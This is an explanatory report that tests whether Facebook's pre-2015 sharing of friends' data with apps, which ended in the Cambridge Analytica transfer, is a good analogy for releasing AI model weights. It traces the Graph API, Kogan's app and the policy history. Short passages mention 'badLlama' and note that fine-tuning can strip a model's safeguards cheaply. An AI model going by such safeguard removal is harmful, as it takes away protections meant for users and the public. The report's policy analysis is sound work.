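# Facebook's developer platform before Cambridge Analytica as an analogy for releasing AI model weights

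## What is being compared, and how to test the comparison

In 2007 Facebook launched the Platform, a system that let outside developers build apps using Facebook accounts and data. Until 2015, an app could collect information about the person who installed it and about that person's friends, even if they had not installed it. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, built such an app and passed data from it to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 and told those who held the data to delete it, but could not get it back. In March 2018, reports that copies still existed caused an international scandal. Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

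An AI developer also decides what to give outsiders. Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which is enough to run the model with standard software. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or post it for anyone to download. Meta, formerly Facebook, Inc., was already releasing research models openly before its best-known open-weight family, Llama, appeared in 2023. In August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026), it released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would also open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta cannot take back the copies that people download. This resemblance to Facebook's developer platform makes the comparison tempting, as does the presence of the same company and chief executive in both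 stories.

### APIs, weights and kinds of openness

An application programming interface (API) defines the requests one program can send to another and the form of the replies. Facebook's was called the Graph API. When an app requested a user's list of friends, for example, Facebook's server checked the app's permissions before sending the list. Facebook could log each request and refuse later ones, but it had no technical control over replies already stored on someone else's computer.

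In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, Kevin Bankston, who spent about four years building Facebook's AI policy team before returning to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, described a model's weights as a mathematical map of word fragments. Training creates the map by running a vast amount of text through an algorithm that gives each fragment its own place, so that "dog" ends up near "puppy". The model can't produce any output without the weights, and no human can read them the way a programmer reads code.

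A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a chat page or API on servers run by its developer or a partner. Companies that sell this access can monitor how customers use the model and ban bad actors, as Time noted when it contrasted Meta with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The downloader can run it privately and fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives a harmless example, a model retrained on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics, and a more harmful one, "badLlama", a version of Meta's model without its safeguards.

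"Open source" is a stricter term, although companies use it loosely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that in software and science it traditionally means that code, data and methods are all public. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Llama 3.2's licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited certain uses, and Nobel and colleagues count both terms as breaches of the standard definition of open source.

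Not everyone who can download a model can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the release of a system component and practical access to it. The paper estimates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, whereas small models derived from DeepSeek's ran on a personal computer.

The Platform partly resembles both kinds of AI release. As with a closed model, apps had to go through the company's servers. But the data they received stayed useful after Facebook cut the connection, and in that respect it resembled published weights. The answers from a closed model can also stay useful, because a customer can use them to train a smaller model that gains some of the larger one's ability. This is called distillation, and Meta used it to make Glimmer from its proprietary Muse Spark.

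### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from Facebook to open weights goes as follows.

1. Facebook gave outsiders something they could copy.
2. It relied on rules to govern downstream use, meaning whatever others did with the data after receiving them.
3. It learned of a serious breach late.
4. It could not undo the breach, because it had no means of recall: it could neither get back every copy nor make the copies unusable.
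5. A developer that publishes weights also gives outsiders something they can copy, relies on a licence, may learn of misuse late or never, and has no means of recall.
6. So the release of weights deserves the distrust that the Platform earned.

Step 5 has good support. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They doubt that licences do much to make up for this, and cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence forbade it. On detecting misuse, Solaiman and colleagues point out that a malicious user can host a model on private hardware and adapt it with nobody watching.

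Step 6 is much less secure because it is unclear whether the distrust should apply to the company, to the practice of handing over copies, or to reliance on rules that nobody can enforce. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), for example, the blogger Mike Masnick agrees with nearly everything Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, now says about open models, but does not trust him with any of it. Masnick complains that Facebook turned an open web into a closed silo and sued a company that tried to build on top of it. A reader who shares that complaint could distrust Meta thoroughly and still want weights published, preferably by someone other than Meta.

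The argument also has a gap between steps 4 and 6. The first four steps describe a loss of control but no harm, so the argument needs some account of how that loss led to harm.

### When a similarity counts

Philosophers of science have long studied this kind of problem because scientists constantly reason from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse sorted the features of any two compared things into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the features both things share, the negative analogy of those only one has, and the neutral analogy of those nobody has yet been able to place in either group. The neutral analogy is the interesting one because any prediction concerns a feature in that group.

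A long list of similarities proves little by itself. Hesse required the shared features to be causally related, within the familiar case, to the feature one hopes to infer. Paul Bartha, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on analogy, defends two related conditions. The familiar case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. For this comparison, then, a similarity counts only if it helps cause the outcome.

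One of Bartha's examples shows how the rule works. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets circle the Sun, take their light from it and obey the same law of gravitation as the Earth, and that some of them turn on an axis as the Earth does. He thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they too have inhabitants. The similarities are real, but obeying gravity does not produce life, since a bare rock obeys it as well. Sunlight is more relevant because it supplies energy that living things use. But the argument fails for a planet without liquid water, however many other similarities it has, because life as we know it depends on liquid water.

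The same rule rules out one striking similarity between the Platform and open weights, which is that Meta is involved in both. Meta's involvement is not what makes weights irretrievable, since DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, cannot recall its published weights either. Who released the material may still bear on who should answer for it, but that is a different outcome. Copyability meets the rule better, because copying a file is easy and leaves the original intact, so a holder of profiles or weights can return or delete one copy and keep another.

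Copyability explains less about harm than about loss of control. Friend data (information about people who had not installed an app, obtained through a friend who had) described particular people who never agreed to its use in political profiling. Any harm from released weights comes from what someone does by running the model. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Bankston treats marginal risk as the central question for any restriction, and compares open models with both closed models and ordinary internet searches. The harm therefore arises differently in the two cases, even where control is lost in the same way. A single verdict on the whole analogy would hide this difference, so this report tests access, checks, recall, responsibility, harm and the drawbacks of closing access separately.

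### Who has drawn the comparison

Nobody appears to have published the argument in full, and the six steps above are a reconstruction. Several writers have come near it.

Jonathan Taplin, a writer and emeritus director of a media laboratory at the University of Southern California, comes closest to making this comparison. In The Hill's *Move fast and break things?*, written in 2024 while California was considering an AI safety bill, Taplin argued that nobody can take back weights once they are public, that Meta can't even see what users do with them, and that for Meta open-source AI means taking no responsibility for what goes wrong. Taplin called this a "familiar pattern" for the company. That pattern covers privacy, mental health, civil discourse and culture, but Taplin never mentions Cambridge Analytica. Taplin compares who profits and who bears the harm, so the op-ed supports the part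 of the analogy about responsibility more than the part about copying.

David Evan Harris worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams before writing about the first Llama model. *What happens when open source AI falls into the wrong hands?* (Harris, 2023) starts from the model's leak by a researcher to whom Meta had given access. This is arguably a closer match to the Kogan transfer than any deliberate release, since in both cases the company gave a researcher access and the material then reached people it had not approved. According to CITRIS, the University of California institute with which Harris is affiliated, the op-ed warned that anyone with sufficient hardware could run the model without safety systems, and that the model could make false content more convincing.

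US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that models like Llama, once public, "will always be available to bad actors", in a letter quoted in Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*. Transformer asked Meta how it enforces Llama's terms of use, got no reply, and could find no public case of enforcement. The article still allows that the benefits of releasing weights might well outweigh the downsides.

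Other people had the background to make the comparison. Sandy Parakilas policed outside apps at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, Roger McNamee was an early investor who became a critic, and Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative design. None of the three seems to have published a detailed comparison of the Platform with open weights. Bankston has worked at Meta and discussed open models at length in the 2024 interview, but he mentioned neither the Platform nor Cambridge Analytica.

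*Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let's Learn from Social Media Mistakes* (Kaffee and Pistilli, 2025) does bring Cambridge Analytica into a discussion of open models, but draws the opposite lesson. It argues that the scandal hurt because people discovered that a place for self-expression had become a tool of surveillance. Chatbots now collect confidences far more intimate than anything people posted on Facebook. The paper presents open models as part of the remedy, since a person or an organisation can run one locally and decide where the conversations go. Kaffee leads European policy work at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, so the argument suits her employer, but it is a serious one. It attributes the scandal to a single company's possession of everyone's data, whereas the six-step argument attributes it to the company's willingness to share that data. The scandal required both, so it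 can be used to support either lesson.

### The rival analogy: open-source software

Meta prefers to compare its models to Linux, the freely available operating system that now runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Zuckerberg made the comparison when the company released a version of Llama in 2024. Bankston adds the Netscape browser, whose release as open source in the 1990s led to Firefox, an alternative to Microsoft's browser. On this view, openness spreads power and improves security, because thousands of outsiders can inspect the code and fix its faults, so the natural policy is to publish the models and let the community work on them.

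The impossibility of recall was the worst feature of the Facebook story, but it is an advantage for businesses that build on released weights. A business with its own copy can keep using the same version for as long as it likes, while one that builds on a closed model depends on the seller's prices and continued goodwill. Facebook's history gives some support to this argument. Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* opens with the interviewer's remark that most of the big announcements from Facebook's developer conferences, including the original Platform, are now dead or massively constrained. Developers who built on those products had no copy they could keep using.

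The software analogy has to pass the same causal test, and it only partly does. Linux improves because a programmer who finds a fault can read the faulty lines, work out why they fail and submit a correction, as Intel and AMD regularly do for their own chips. Someone who finds a fault in an open-weight model usually cannot trace its cause. Nobel and colleagues give the example of some chatbots' overuse of the word "delve", which may come from Nigerian English in the training text. Without that text, outsiders can only guess. They also cannot rebuild the model to a new design, because the weights don't reliably show how it was made. They can adjust the existing model by fine-tuning it, but a determined bad actor can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards added after training, which has been done for less than $200.

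The case for outside testing is stronger than the case for outside repair. Researchers working on open models found that the safeguards were fragile. Bankston says the finding was also informative about closed models, because they have similar designs.

Bankston also draws on the 1990s, when US officials tried to keep strong encryption from foreign adversaries and found that software is hard to stop at a border. By that comparison, American limits on open weights would probably fail, and China would get comparable models from France, the United Arab Emirates or its own laboratories in any case. This argument depends on substitutes being available, a condition missing from both the software analogy and the Facebook analogy as stated in the six steps.

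*Untangling AI Openness*, a later article by the legal scholars and engineer who examined the Linux comparison, blames the software analogy for the habit of calling an AI system simply "open" or "closed". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide a system into eight components, including computing power, data, weights and operational records, and say a developer can open each to a different degree. They think treating openness as a two-way choice makes a ban look like the only alternative to full release. Governments restricted particular kinds of open-source code, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing all open-source software. In the authors' reading, the California bill that Taplin supported, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties after release that no developer of a frontier open-weight model could meet.

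## How the Graph API gave apps data about users' friends

Facebook's Platform was always partly open. A developer could get a person's name and profile picture from the Graph API without asking anyone, and could get more with that person's permission. Version 1 of the API, which Kogan's app used, ran from April 2010 to the end of April 2015. It also let a developer get much of the same information if one of the person's friends gave permission.

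### One request, step by step

The API took its name from the "social graph", Facebook's term for people and their connections to everything they care about. As Facebook explained in its 2012 developer documentation, every person, page, photo and event in the graph had an identifying number. A program fetched an item by sending Facebook's server a web address that contained the number. Adding a word such as "likes" to the address fetched the item's connections of that kind.

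Suppose that Ruth installs a travel app in 2013 and that her friend Tom has never heard of it.

1. Ruth presses the app's "sign in with Facebook" button and enters her Facebook username and password in a pop-up window.
2. A permission screen lists the kinds of information that the app wants about her and about her friends. She can accept the list or give up on the app.
3. If she accepts, Facebook issues an access token, a string of characters that proves her permission, and the token passes to the developer's server.
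4. The developer's server asks the Graph API for Tom's home town, say, and attaches Ruth's token. Facebook's server checks what Ruth has allowed and what Tom's settings permit, then replies with a few lines of labelled text that a program can read.
5. The developer's server stores the reply.

The Australian Information Commissioner's *Statement of Claim* (2020), which opened a lawsuit against Facebook, describes the first two steps and adds that Ruth could refuse individual items only for a few special permissions. *Collateral damage of Facebook third-party applications*, by Symeonidis, Biczók and colleagues, traces the rest of the route, which ends on servers outside Facebook's systems. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc* (2019) notes that the sample permission screens Facebook supplied listed the information an app wanted but not what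 the developer would do with it. To find that out, Ruth had to follow a link to the app's own privacy policy.

Tom has no part in any of these steps. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which Facebook settled, alleges that the company sent apps friends' data with only the installer's permission. Tom also has no way to find out which apps his friends use.

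Facebook expected developers to keep copies of the data. Its documentation recommended that apps store data on their own servers and use a Facebook service that notified them of changes, because this made apps faster and more reliable. Facebook later told the Canadian investigators that it did not "disclose" information to apps but gave them "access" to it. The commissioner rejected the distinction, and it is hard to see a difference once an app has stored the data on its own server.

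Facebook still had some leverage over developers, because profiles go out of date as people move and change jobs. An app that needed current information had to keep requesting it, whereas a downloaded model works as well next year as it does today. Facebook could therefore threaten to cut off future data. That threat mattered to a developer with a continuing business, but much less to someone who wanted one large collection and already had it.

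### What apps could ask about friends

Developers requested friend data through permissions whose names began with "friends", such as friends_birthday and friends_location. The U.S. Department of Justice lists thirty kinds of information that an app could obtain about a friend. They included ordinary profile entries, such as birthday, home town, current city, schools and jobs, as well as more sensitive relationship details and religious and political views. Many of the rest recorded what the friend did: likes, groups, events, check-ins, status updates, notes, photos and videos, and logs of what the friend read, listened to, watched and played. An app could also see whether a friend was online.

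Kogan's app took a small part of the friend data available through the Graph API. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Facebook gave it friends' public profile details, birthdates, current cities and the pages they had liked. But the U.S. complaint cites research suggesting that likes predict people's personality traits, sometimes better than their friends and family can.

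Tom could have prevented the transfer by changing a setting, if he had known where to find it. In *Canada (Privacy Commissioner) v. Facebook, Inc*, Rennie (2024), writing for Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, calls the setting "Information Accessible Through Your Friends", while the U.S. complaint calls it "Apps others use". By default, it shared every category except "Religious and political views" and "Interested in". It was at the bottom of a page about apps, separate from the main privacy page, and a person who used no apps had little reason to go there.

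The more familiar privacy controls did not distinguish between a friend and the friend's apps. If Tom showed his home town only to friends, Ruth's apps could still request it, because Ruth was a friend. He could hide it from her apps by marking it "Only me", but then Ruth could not see it either. He could also switch off the Platform for his account, but then he could not use any apps himself. The U.S. Department of Justice says only a very low percentage of users changed either of the two app settings.

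Facebook told the Canadian investigators that everybody knew apps worked this way. It pointed to its data policy, which explained the practice and gave the example of a music app that shows what friends are listening to. But the policy was about 9,100 words long, and people agreed to it when they joined Facebook, perhaps years before a given app existed.

The low rate of opting out could mean that people were content or that they didn't know apps could collect their data through friends. Symeonidis and colleagues asked 114 people, and 81% were very or extremely concerned that apps could do this without their approval. The researchers recruited participants from their own extended circles of friends, so the percentage is weak evidence about Facebook's users in general. It still gives some reason to doubt that people who kept the default setting had agreed to it.

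### How many people one app could reach

Suppose that a share p of Facebook's users install an app and that Tom has k friends. Each friend has a probability of 1 − p of not installing it. If the friends decide independently, the probability that none of them installs it is (1 − p)^k. Tom is exposed if at least one does, so his probability of exposure is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one user in a thousand installs an app (p = 0.001), the app can request data about roughly 26% of people who have 300 friends (k = 300), unless they have opted out.

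Symeonidis and colleagues applied the same formula to real apps from 2012 to 2014, when Facebook had about 1.1 billion monthly users. TripAdvisor, the most popular app they studied that collected friends' data, had about 10 million. For someone with 200 friends, the formula gives about an 84% chance that at least one friend had installed TripAdvisor, and they reported a figure above 80%.

People copy their friends, so it is not quite right to assume that they install apps independently. The researchers simulated networks of up to a million people with an average of 200 friends each. In networks with a few extremely popular members, copying raised exposure somewhat, because those members became more likely to install the app and each of them exposed many others. In networks of tight-knit groups, copying lowered exposure, because a new installer mostly exposed people whom another friend had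 already exposed. For apps with millions of users, the probability of exposure remained high under all these assumptions.

A company with several apps could learn more about each person by combining what the apps had collected, because every API reply included the person's Facebook ID. One provider, Vipo Komunikacijos, offered 163 apps.

Kogan's app had far fewer users than TripAdvisor. Symeonidis and colleagues repeat a press figure of 270,000 installers, while the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gives about 300,000. Dividing 87 million people by these numbers gives 322 or 290 people per installer. That ratio is believable because most Facebook users had more than 200 friends, and when so few people install an app, most of those exposed have only one friend who did. The total is therefore close to the number of installers multiplied by the average number of friends.

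Facebook says that the 87 million figure substantially overestimates the app's reach. The figure is best read as an upper limit because it includes people who were not friends with the installer while the app was installed, and people who changed their settings during the period to stop apps from getting their data through friends.

The Canadian figures look much stranger, as do those for Australia.

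| Place | Installers | Friends affected | Friends affected per local installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | about 300,000 | about 87,000,000 | 290 |
| Canada | 272 | about 622,000 | about 2,290 |
| Prince Edward Island (Canada) | 0 | 2,818 | none installed it |
| Australia | about 53 | about 311,074 | about 5,870 |

Most of the 622,000 affected Canadians were probably friends of people who installed the app in other countries, which would explain why Canada had eight times as many affected users per installer as the world overall. The Canadian commissioner's report does not say this outright, but supports it. It defines an "installing user" as anyone who added the app, wherever that person lived, and counts Canadians who were friends of such users. Nobody in Prince Edward Island, Yukon or the Northwest Territories installed the app, so the installers who exposed 2,818, 647 and 768 people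 there, respectively, must have lived elsewhere.

Those installers could still have lived in other parts of Canada, but that is unlikely to explain the national total. If each of the 272 Canadian installers had 300 friends, all Canadian and none shared, they would account for 81,600 people, about an eighth of the total. Foreign installers would need an average of fewer than two Canadian friends each to account for the other 540,000 or so. The Australian Information Commissioner describes the 311,074 Australians as friends of installers "worldwide", which removes most of the remaining doubt.

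Each person who installed Kogan's app gave him data about more people, so the size of his collection depended on how many people he could recruit. Model weights don't have to be gathered this way, because a single download contains the whole model.

### Why Facebook offered friend data

Friend data made many apps more useful. TripAdvisor could show people which of their friends had visited the same place, and a horoscope app could use friends' birthdays. Apps in turn made Facebook more attractive to users. According to Rennie, Facebook depended on attracting and keeping users so that it could sell advertising, and it earned more as advertisers knew more about those users. By 2013 outside developers had made 41 million apps available on Facebook.

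Facebook did not charge developers for access, but some of its internal emails discussed making them buy advertising in return. The emails became public through a lawsuit in which Six4Three, the maker of an app called Pikinis, tried to make Facebook share information on the friends of the app's users. In its *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018), Facebook says it explored several business models and decided to keep the Platform free, and that it has never sold people's data. It also says Six4Three picked the emails to tell one side of the story.

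Advertising may still have affected who kept access. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook considered a plan in 2013 to cut off certain data permissions for apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data. Both accounts could be true, because a company can charge nothing for data and still be slower to take it away from its best customers.

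In return for access, Facebook imposed a rule it called "reciprocity". The 2013 version required developers who used Facebook's APIs to build personalised or social apps to let people easily share their experiences back to Facebook. A game, for example, had to let players post their scores there. Facebook stresses that people could choose whether to share, but the rule still brought it new material from other companies' products. Some of the friend data that apps could request, such as music and fitness activity, had presumably reached Facebook through apps.

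All this gave Facebook a commercial reason to share data freely, and copying the data cost it almost nothing. The people whose data it shared had no part in the deal between Facebook and the developer, and Ruth, who did give permission, had little reason to think about Tom.

### Warnings before the change

Canada's privacy commissioner objected to the sharing of friends' data four years before Kogan launched his app. At the time, developers could by default receive almost everything about a user and the user's friends, and users did not see a list of the data an app would receive. After an investigation in 2009, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that Facebook limit apps to the data they needed, explain each request and obtain express consent. It also recommended that Facebook ban the disclosure of any information about people who had not added the app themselves.

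Facebook declined and in August 2009 proposed a system of permissions instead. The commissioner accepted this and did not pursue the ban. The screen that Ruth saw was thus a response to an early warning. It was a real improvement for people who installed apps but did much less for their friends.

Facebook and the commissioner later disagreed about what they had settled. Facebook argued that it had built the system the commissioner agreed to, and that the commissioner had told it in 2010 that the measures were sufficient. The commissioner replied that consent means little without information, and that Facebook checked only whether an app's link to a privacy policy worked, not whether the policy explained anything. This is a strong answer about the treatment of installers, but Facebook has more of a case about friends, because everyone involved knew that the new system would let installers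 pass on their friends' data. If the commissioner had held out for the ban and won, Kogan's app could have collected data about its roughly 300,000 installers but none of their friends.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that Facebook deceived users by telling them they could restrict information to friends, when their friends' apps could still collect it. Facebook settled, and the resulting order became final in August 2012. It forbade Facebook to misrepresent how much control users had over their information or how far it made that information available to third parties. It also required a privacy programme and an independent assessment every two years. The order did not forbid sharing friend data, so Facebook could continue the practice if it described it honestly.

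Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a reminder to its main privacy page that people "can always share your information with others, including apps". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook removed the reminder from the desktop site about four months after the order took effect, and from the mobile version in about March 2013. Rennie, describing the years 2013 to 2015, writes as if the reminder was still there. The U.S. complaint is the better source here because it gives dates and screenshots for the removal.

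Facebook's own staff had also begun to worry. In September 2013 they audited a group of apps and found that the apps had made hundreds of millions of requests in 30 days for data including friends' photos, likes and work histories. One app made more than 450 million requests, about 33 for each of its monthly users, or roughly one per user per day. An employee who saw the results was surprised that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". A month later, senior managers noted that developers were widely misusing the friend permissions.

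By then Facebook had already decided to act. It wrote in an internal document in August 2013 that users should not serve as a proxy for friends who had shown no interest in an app, which was close to what the Canadian privacy commissioner had said in 2009. Facebook left version 1 of the Graph API running for twenty months after that document.

### Version 2 and the companies that kept access

Facebook announced version 2 of the Graph API at its developer conference on 30 April 2014. In the keynote, it acknowledged that people were sometimes surprised when a friend shared their data with an app, and promised that from now on "everyone has to choose to share their own data". New apps had to use version 2 immediately. Most could no longer request the likes, photos or home towns of people who had not installed them. An app that wanted more than basic information about its own users first had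 to pass App Review, in which Facebook checked whether the app needed the data.

Facebook gave existing apps a year to adapt. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Facebook told developers about this grace period but not users, who could reasonably have concluded from the keynote that the sharing had stopped. Kogan's app, launched in November 2013, was among the existing apps that could keep collecting friend data until spring 2015. Reports that managers considered in 2014 showed that more than 13,000 apps were requesting friend data every day.

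There was a practical case for some delay, because an app that depended on friend data could stop working if Facebook withdrew it overnight, which would hurt the app's users as well as its developer. But a grace period also gives notice to anyone who wants to collect as much data as possible before the deadline. Facebook could have reduced that risk by limiting each app's requests during the year, since they all passed through its servers. A developer that publishes model weights can't limit use this way, because requests to downloaded copies don't pass through the developer's servers.

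Version 2 may also have exposed friends' data. Symeonidis and colleagues report that they could still retrieve up to fourteen profile attributes of arbitrary friends through versions 2.0 to 2.3, the last of which remained in use until July 2017. They reported the problem to Facebook and had received no reply by April 2018. Their findings conflict with the official descriptions of version 2, which agree that it largely ended access to friend data.

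Some companies kept access with Facebook's approval. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada names Netflix, Microsoft, Spotify and the Royal Bank of Canada among those that could still use "various capabilities including access to user data" outside the rules of version 2, but does not say which of them received friend data. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges, without naming the companies, that more than two dozen "Whitelisted Developers", including gaming, retail and technology companies and makers of dating apps, continued to receive friend data after April 2015. For some of them, this allegedly included friends' likes, photos, religion and relationship status.

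The Six4Three emails drew attention in 2018 to these white lists and to an accusation that Facebook used access to its data against competitors. Six4Three itself had received no extension. Facebook replied that the extensions were short and only kept people from losing functions while developers updated their apps. It said that white lists were also a normal way to test new features with a few partners, and that some developers could still see a list of a user's friends, with names and profile pictures, but not the friends' private information.

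The distinction is fair, since a list of names reveals much less than a person's religion or likes, but it doesn't explain everything in the U.S. complaint, which describes access to exactly those details, in some cases for years. The sources also disagree about when the exceptions ended. Rennie says Facebook had removed all of them by March 2018, whereas the U.S. complaint says a few developers who had received friend data for a test still had access in June. In July 2019, when the FTC announced a $5 billion settlement over this and other privacy violations, the Daily Herald reported that Facebook called the continued access its own mistake.

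## How the data reached Cambridge Analytica, and what Facebook knew in 2015

Kogan's app was one of thousands that could collect friend data in 2014. It became notorious because of what he did with the data afterwards, which regulators in several countries later reconstructed. The fullest account of the transfer to Cambridge Analytica is in Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2019 ruling against the company. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not answer the charges, so the FTC accepted its own lawyers' version of the facts without a trial.

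The main source on what Facebook knew is a complaint filed against it in July 2019 by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so they remain allegations except where other evidence supports them. Facebook did confirm much of the story in blog posts, in a letter to US attorneys general and in a Canadian court.

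### A research app becomes a business

Kogan launched the app in November 2013 under the name CPWLab, after the laboratory he ran at Cambridge University. According to the SEC, he at first used it only for his own research. He had already worked with Facebook on studies of how people around the world connect and express emotions.

Other researchers at the university had done the work on predicting personality from Facebook likes. They used a standard psychological scale that scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In one example, people who liked George W. Bush, rap and hip-hop, and the film How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days tended to be conservative and conventional. Alexander Nix was chief executive of both Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate, SCL Elections. The two companies wanted to sell this kind of profiling to American political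 campaigns, and their representatives approached Kogan in early 2014.

When Facebook changed its rules on friend data, it gave existing apps a grace period to spare developers a sudden change. Kogan, an academic, had an app that could keep collecting friend data during that period, while a new app could not. This gave his app commercial value, and Phillips writes that it made him an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica.

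On 29 May 2014 Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), and on 4 June it signed a contract with SCL Elections. GSR would collect the profiles of Facebook users in 11 US states, give each person a personality score, match the scores to voter records and send the results to SCL Elections, which was acting for Cambridge Analytica. The buyers paid all the costs, more than $500,000. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Kogan and Nix, which both men settled, the buyers also rewrote the app's terms of use and added survey questions about national security because one client was interested in the subject. Nix approved payments and asked for particular data.

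Some of this change was visible on Facebook. Kogan renamed the app GSRApp on 11 June and "thisisyourdigitallife" on 18 July. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that on 26 July he deleted from the app's description a statement that he would not use the data commercially. In May, Facebook had turned down his request for additional data, but it left the app running.

### From a survey answer to a voter record

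Suppose that Ruth, from the earlier example, is an American who takes paid surveys, and that Tom is still her friend.

1. In the summer of 2014 a survey company, Qualtrics, offers Ruth a few dollars to complete a questionnaire. Her answers give her a score on each of the five personality traits.
2. The survey asks her to let Kogan's app download some of her Facebook data, and promises not to take her name "or any other identifiable information".
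3. Ruth agrees. The app collects her Facebook ID, gender, birth date, current city, likes and list of friends.
4. The app also collects Tom's name, Facebook ID, gender, birth date, current city and likes, unless his settings prevent it.
5. Kogan's algorithm compares the answers of everyone who took the survey with their likes, and works out which likes go with which traits. It then predicts Tom's scores from his likes alone. Kogan generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a prediction.
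6. GSR looks for Tom in the voter records that SCL Elections supplied. If it finds him, it sends back his record with his personality scores attached.

Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added the promise in the second step after half of the participants refused to authorise the app. Phillips found it false because a Facebook ID leads straight to a person's profile. The part about names may have been literally true, since his list of what the app took from people like Ruth does not include their names, but the SEC says the app took those too.

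An undated screenshot that Kogan later gave to Facebook shows another promise to participants: "We will never share your data with companies." The screenshot may date from before the commercial project. The app also collected private messages from some people who installed it. Kogan told a British parliamentary inquiry that these came from 1,000 to 2,000 people and that he did not pass them to SCL.

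According to Phillips, the app had 250,000 to 270,000 American users and collected data about 50 to 65 million of their friends, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. The SEC also gives a figure of about 30 million for the people whose data reached Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's worldwide figure of 87 million counts everyone whose data the app might have collected, whether or not Kogan passed it on. Facebook maintains that Kogan gave Cambridge Analytica data only about Americans, but the Canadian commissioner replied that nothing guaranteed this.

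The first contract mainly gave Cambridge Analytica scores. A second, in January 2015, extended the work to the other 39 states, and Cambridge Analytica paid GSR £200,000 under it. According to the SEC, Cambridge Analytica received names, birthdays, genders, locations, scores and an agreed number of likes. Phillips adds that an extension signed in April covered the data Kogan had used to train his algorithm, and whether people liked any of about 500 pages that Cambridge Analytica had chosen. GSR finished the delivery in May 2015. With the training data, Cambridge Analytica could in principle have built its own prediction model without further help from Kogan.

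The SEC alleges that in the autumn of 2014 Kogan also gave an unnamed "Company A" demographic data and all the page likes of about 30 million Americans, a fuller record of their likes than Cambridge Analytica received. Grewal (2018) said in Facebook's March announcement, *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, that Kogan had also passed data to Christopher Wylie of Eunoia Technologies. This may be the same transfer, but the SEC does not say so.

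### Breaking the rules without breaking in

Grewal, a Facebook lawyer, insisted in the same announcement that this was not a data breach, because nobody had infiltrated Facebook's systems or stolen passwords. He was right about that. Facebook's servers sent Kogan's app the data because Ruth had given permission and Tom's settings allowed it. The servers could not check what Kogan intended to do with it.

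Only Facebook's written rules limited how the data could be used. In a letter to the National Association of Attorneys General, Facebook (2018) quoted the relevant parts of its Platform Policy, which every developer had to accept. The section numbers below come from the July 2014 version, but Facebook says the substance was the same throughout the app's life.

| What Kogan did | Rule it broke |
|---|---|
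| Requested more data than a personality quiz needed | Request only the data your app needs (section 7.4) |
| Scored friends and matched them to voter records | Use friend data only in the installer's experience of the app (section 3.3) |
| Sent the scores to Cambridge Analytica | Do not transfer data, including derived data, to a data broker or advertising-related service (section 3.10) |
| Supplied the underlying profile data for payment | The same rule, and the ban on selling data |

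There is little dispute about these violations. Facebook and the Canadian privacy commissioner fought in court over Facebook's own conduct, but Rennie records that they agreed Kogan had requested too much data, misused friend data, and transferred and sold data to a third party. The words "derived data" matter because Cambridge Analytica first received a set of predictions, and without those words Kogan could have argued that the scores he had calculated were his own to sell.

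Grewal's announcement is less convincing about when the violation began. It says that Kogan gained access "in a legitimate way" and broke the rules only when he passed the data on. But if Kogan requested more data than the app needed, the request itself broke a rule. Even his academic work is hard to reconcile with section 3.3, because studying Tom's personality contributes nothing to Ruth's experience of a quiz.

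Grewal also wrote that "everyone involved gave their consent". But nobody had asked Tom, and Ruth had agreed based on a false promise.

### The suspicions of September 2015

By September 2015, Cambridge Analytica had held the data for months. Some Facebook employees in political advertising, where the company was a customer, already distrusted it. In an email on 22 September, one of them called it "sketchy (to say the least)" and noted how far it had got into their market. The employees asked colleagues to investigate whether it was scraping Facebook (using software to copy information from web pages on a large scale).

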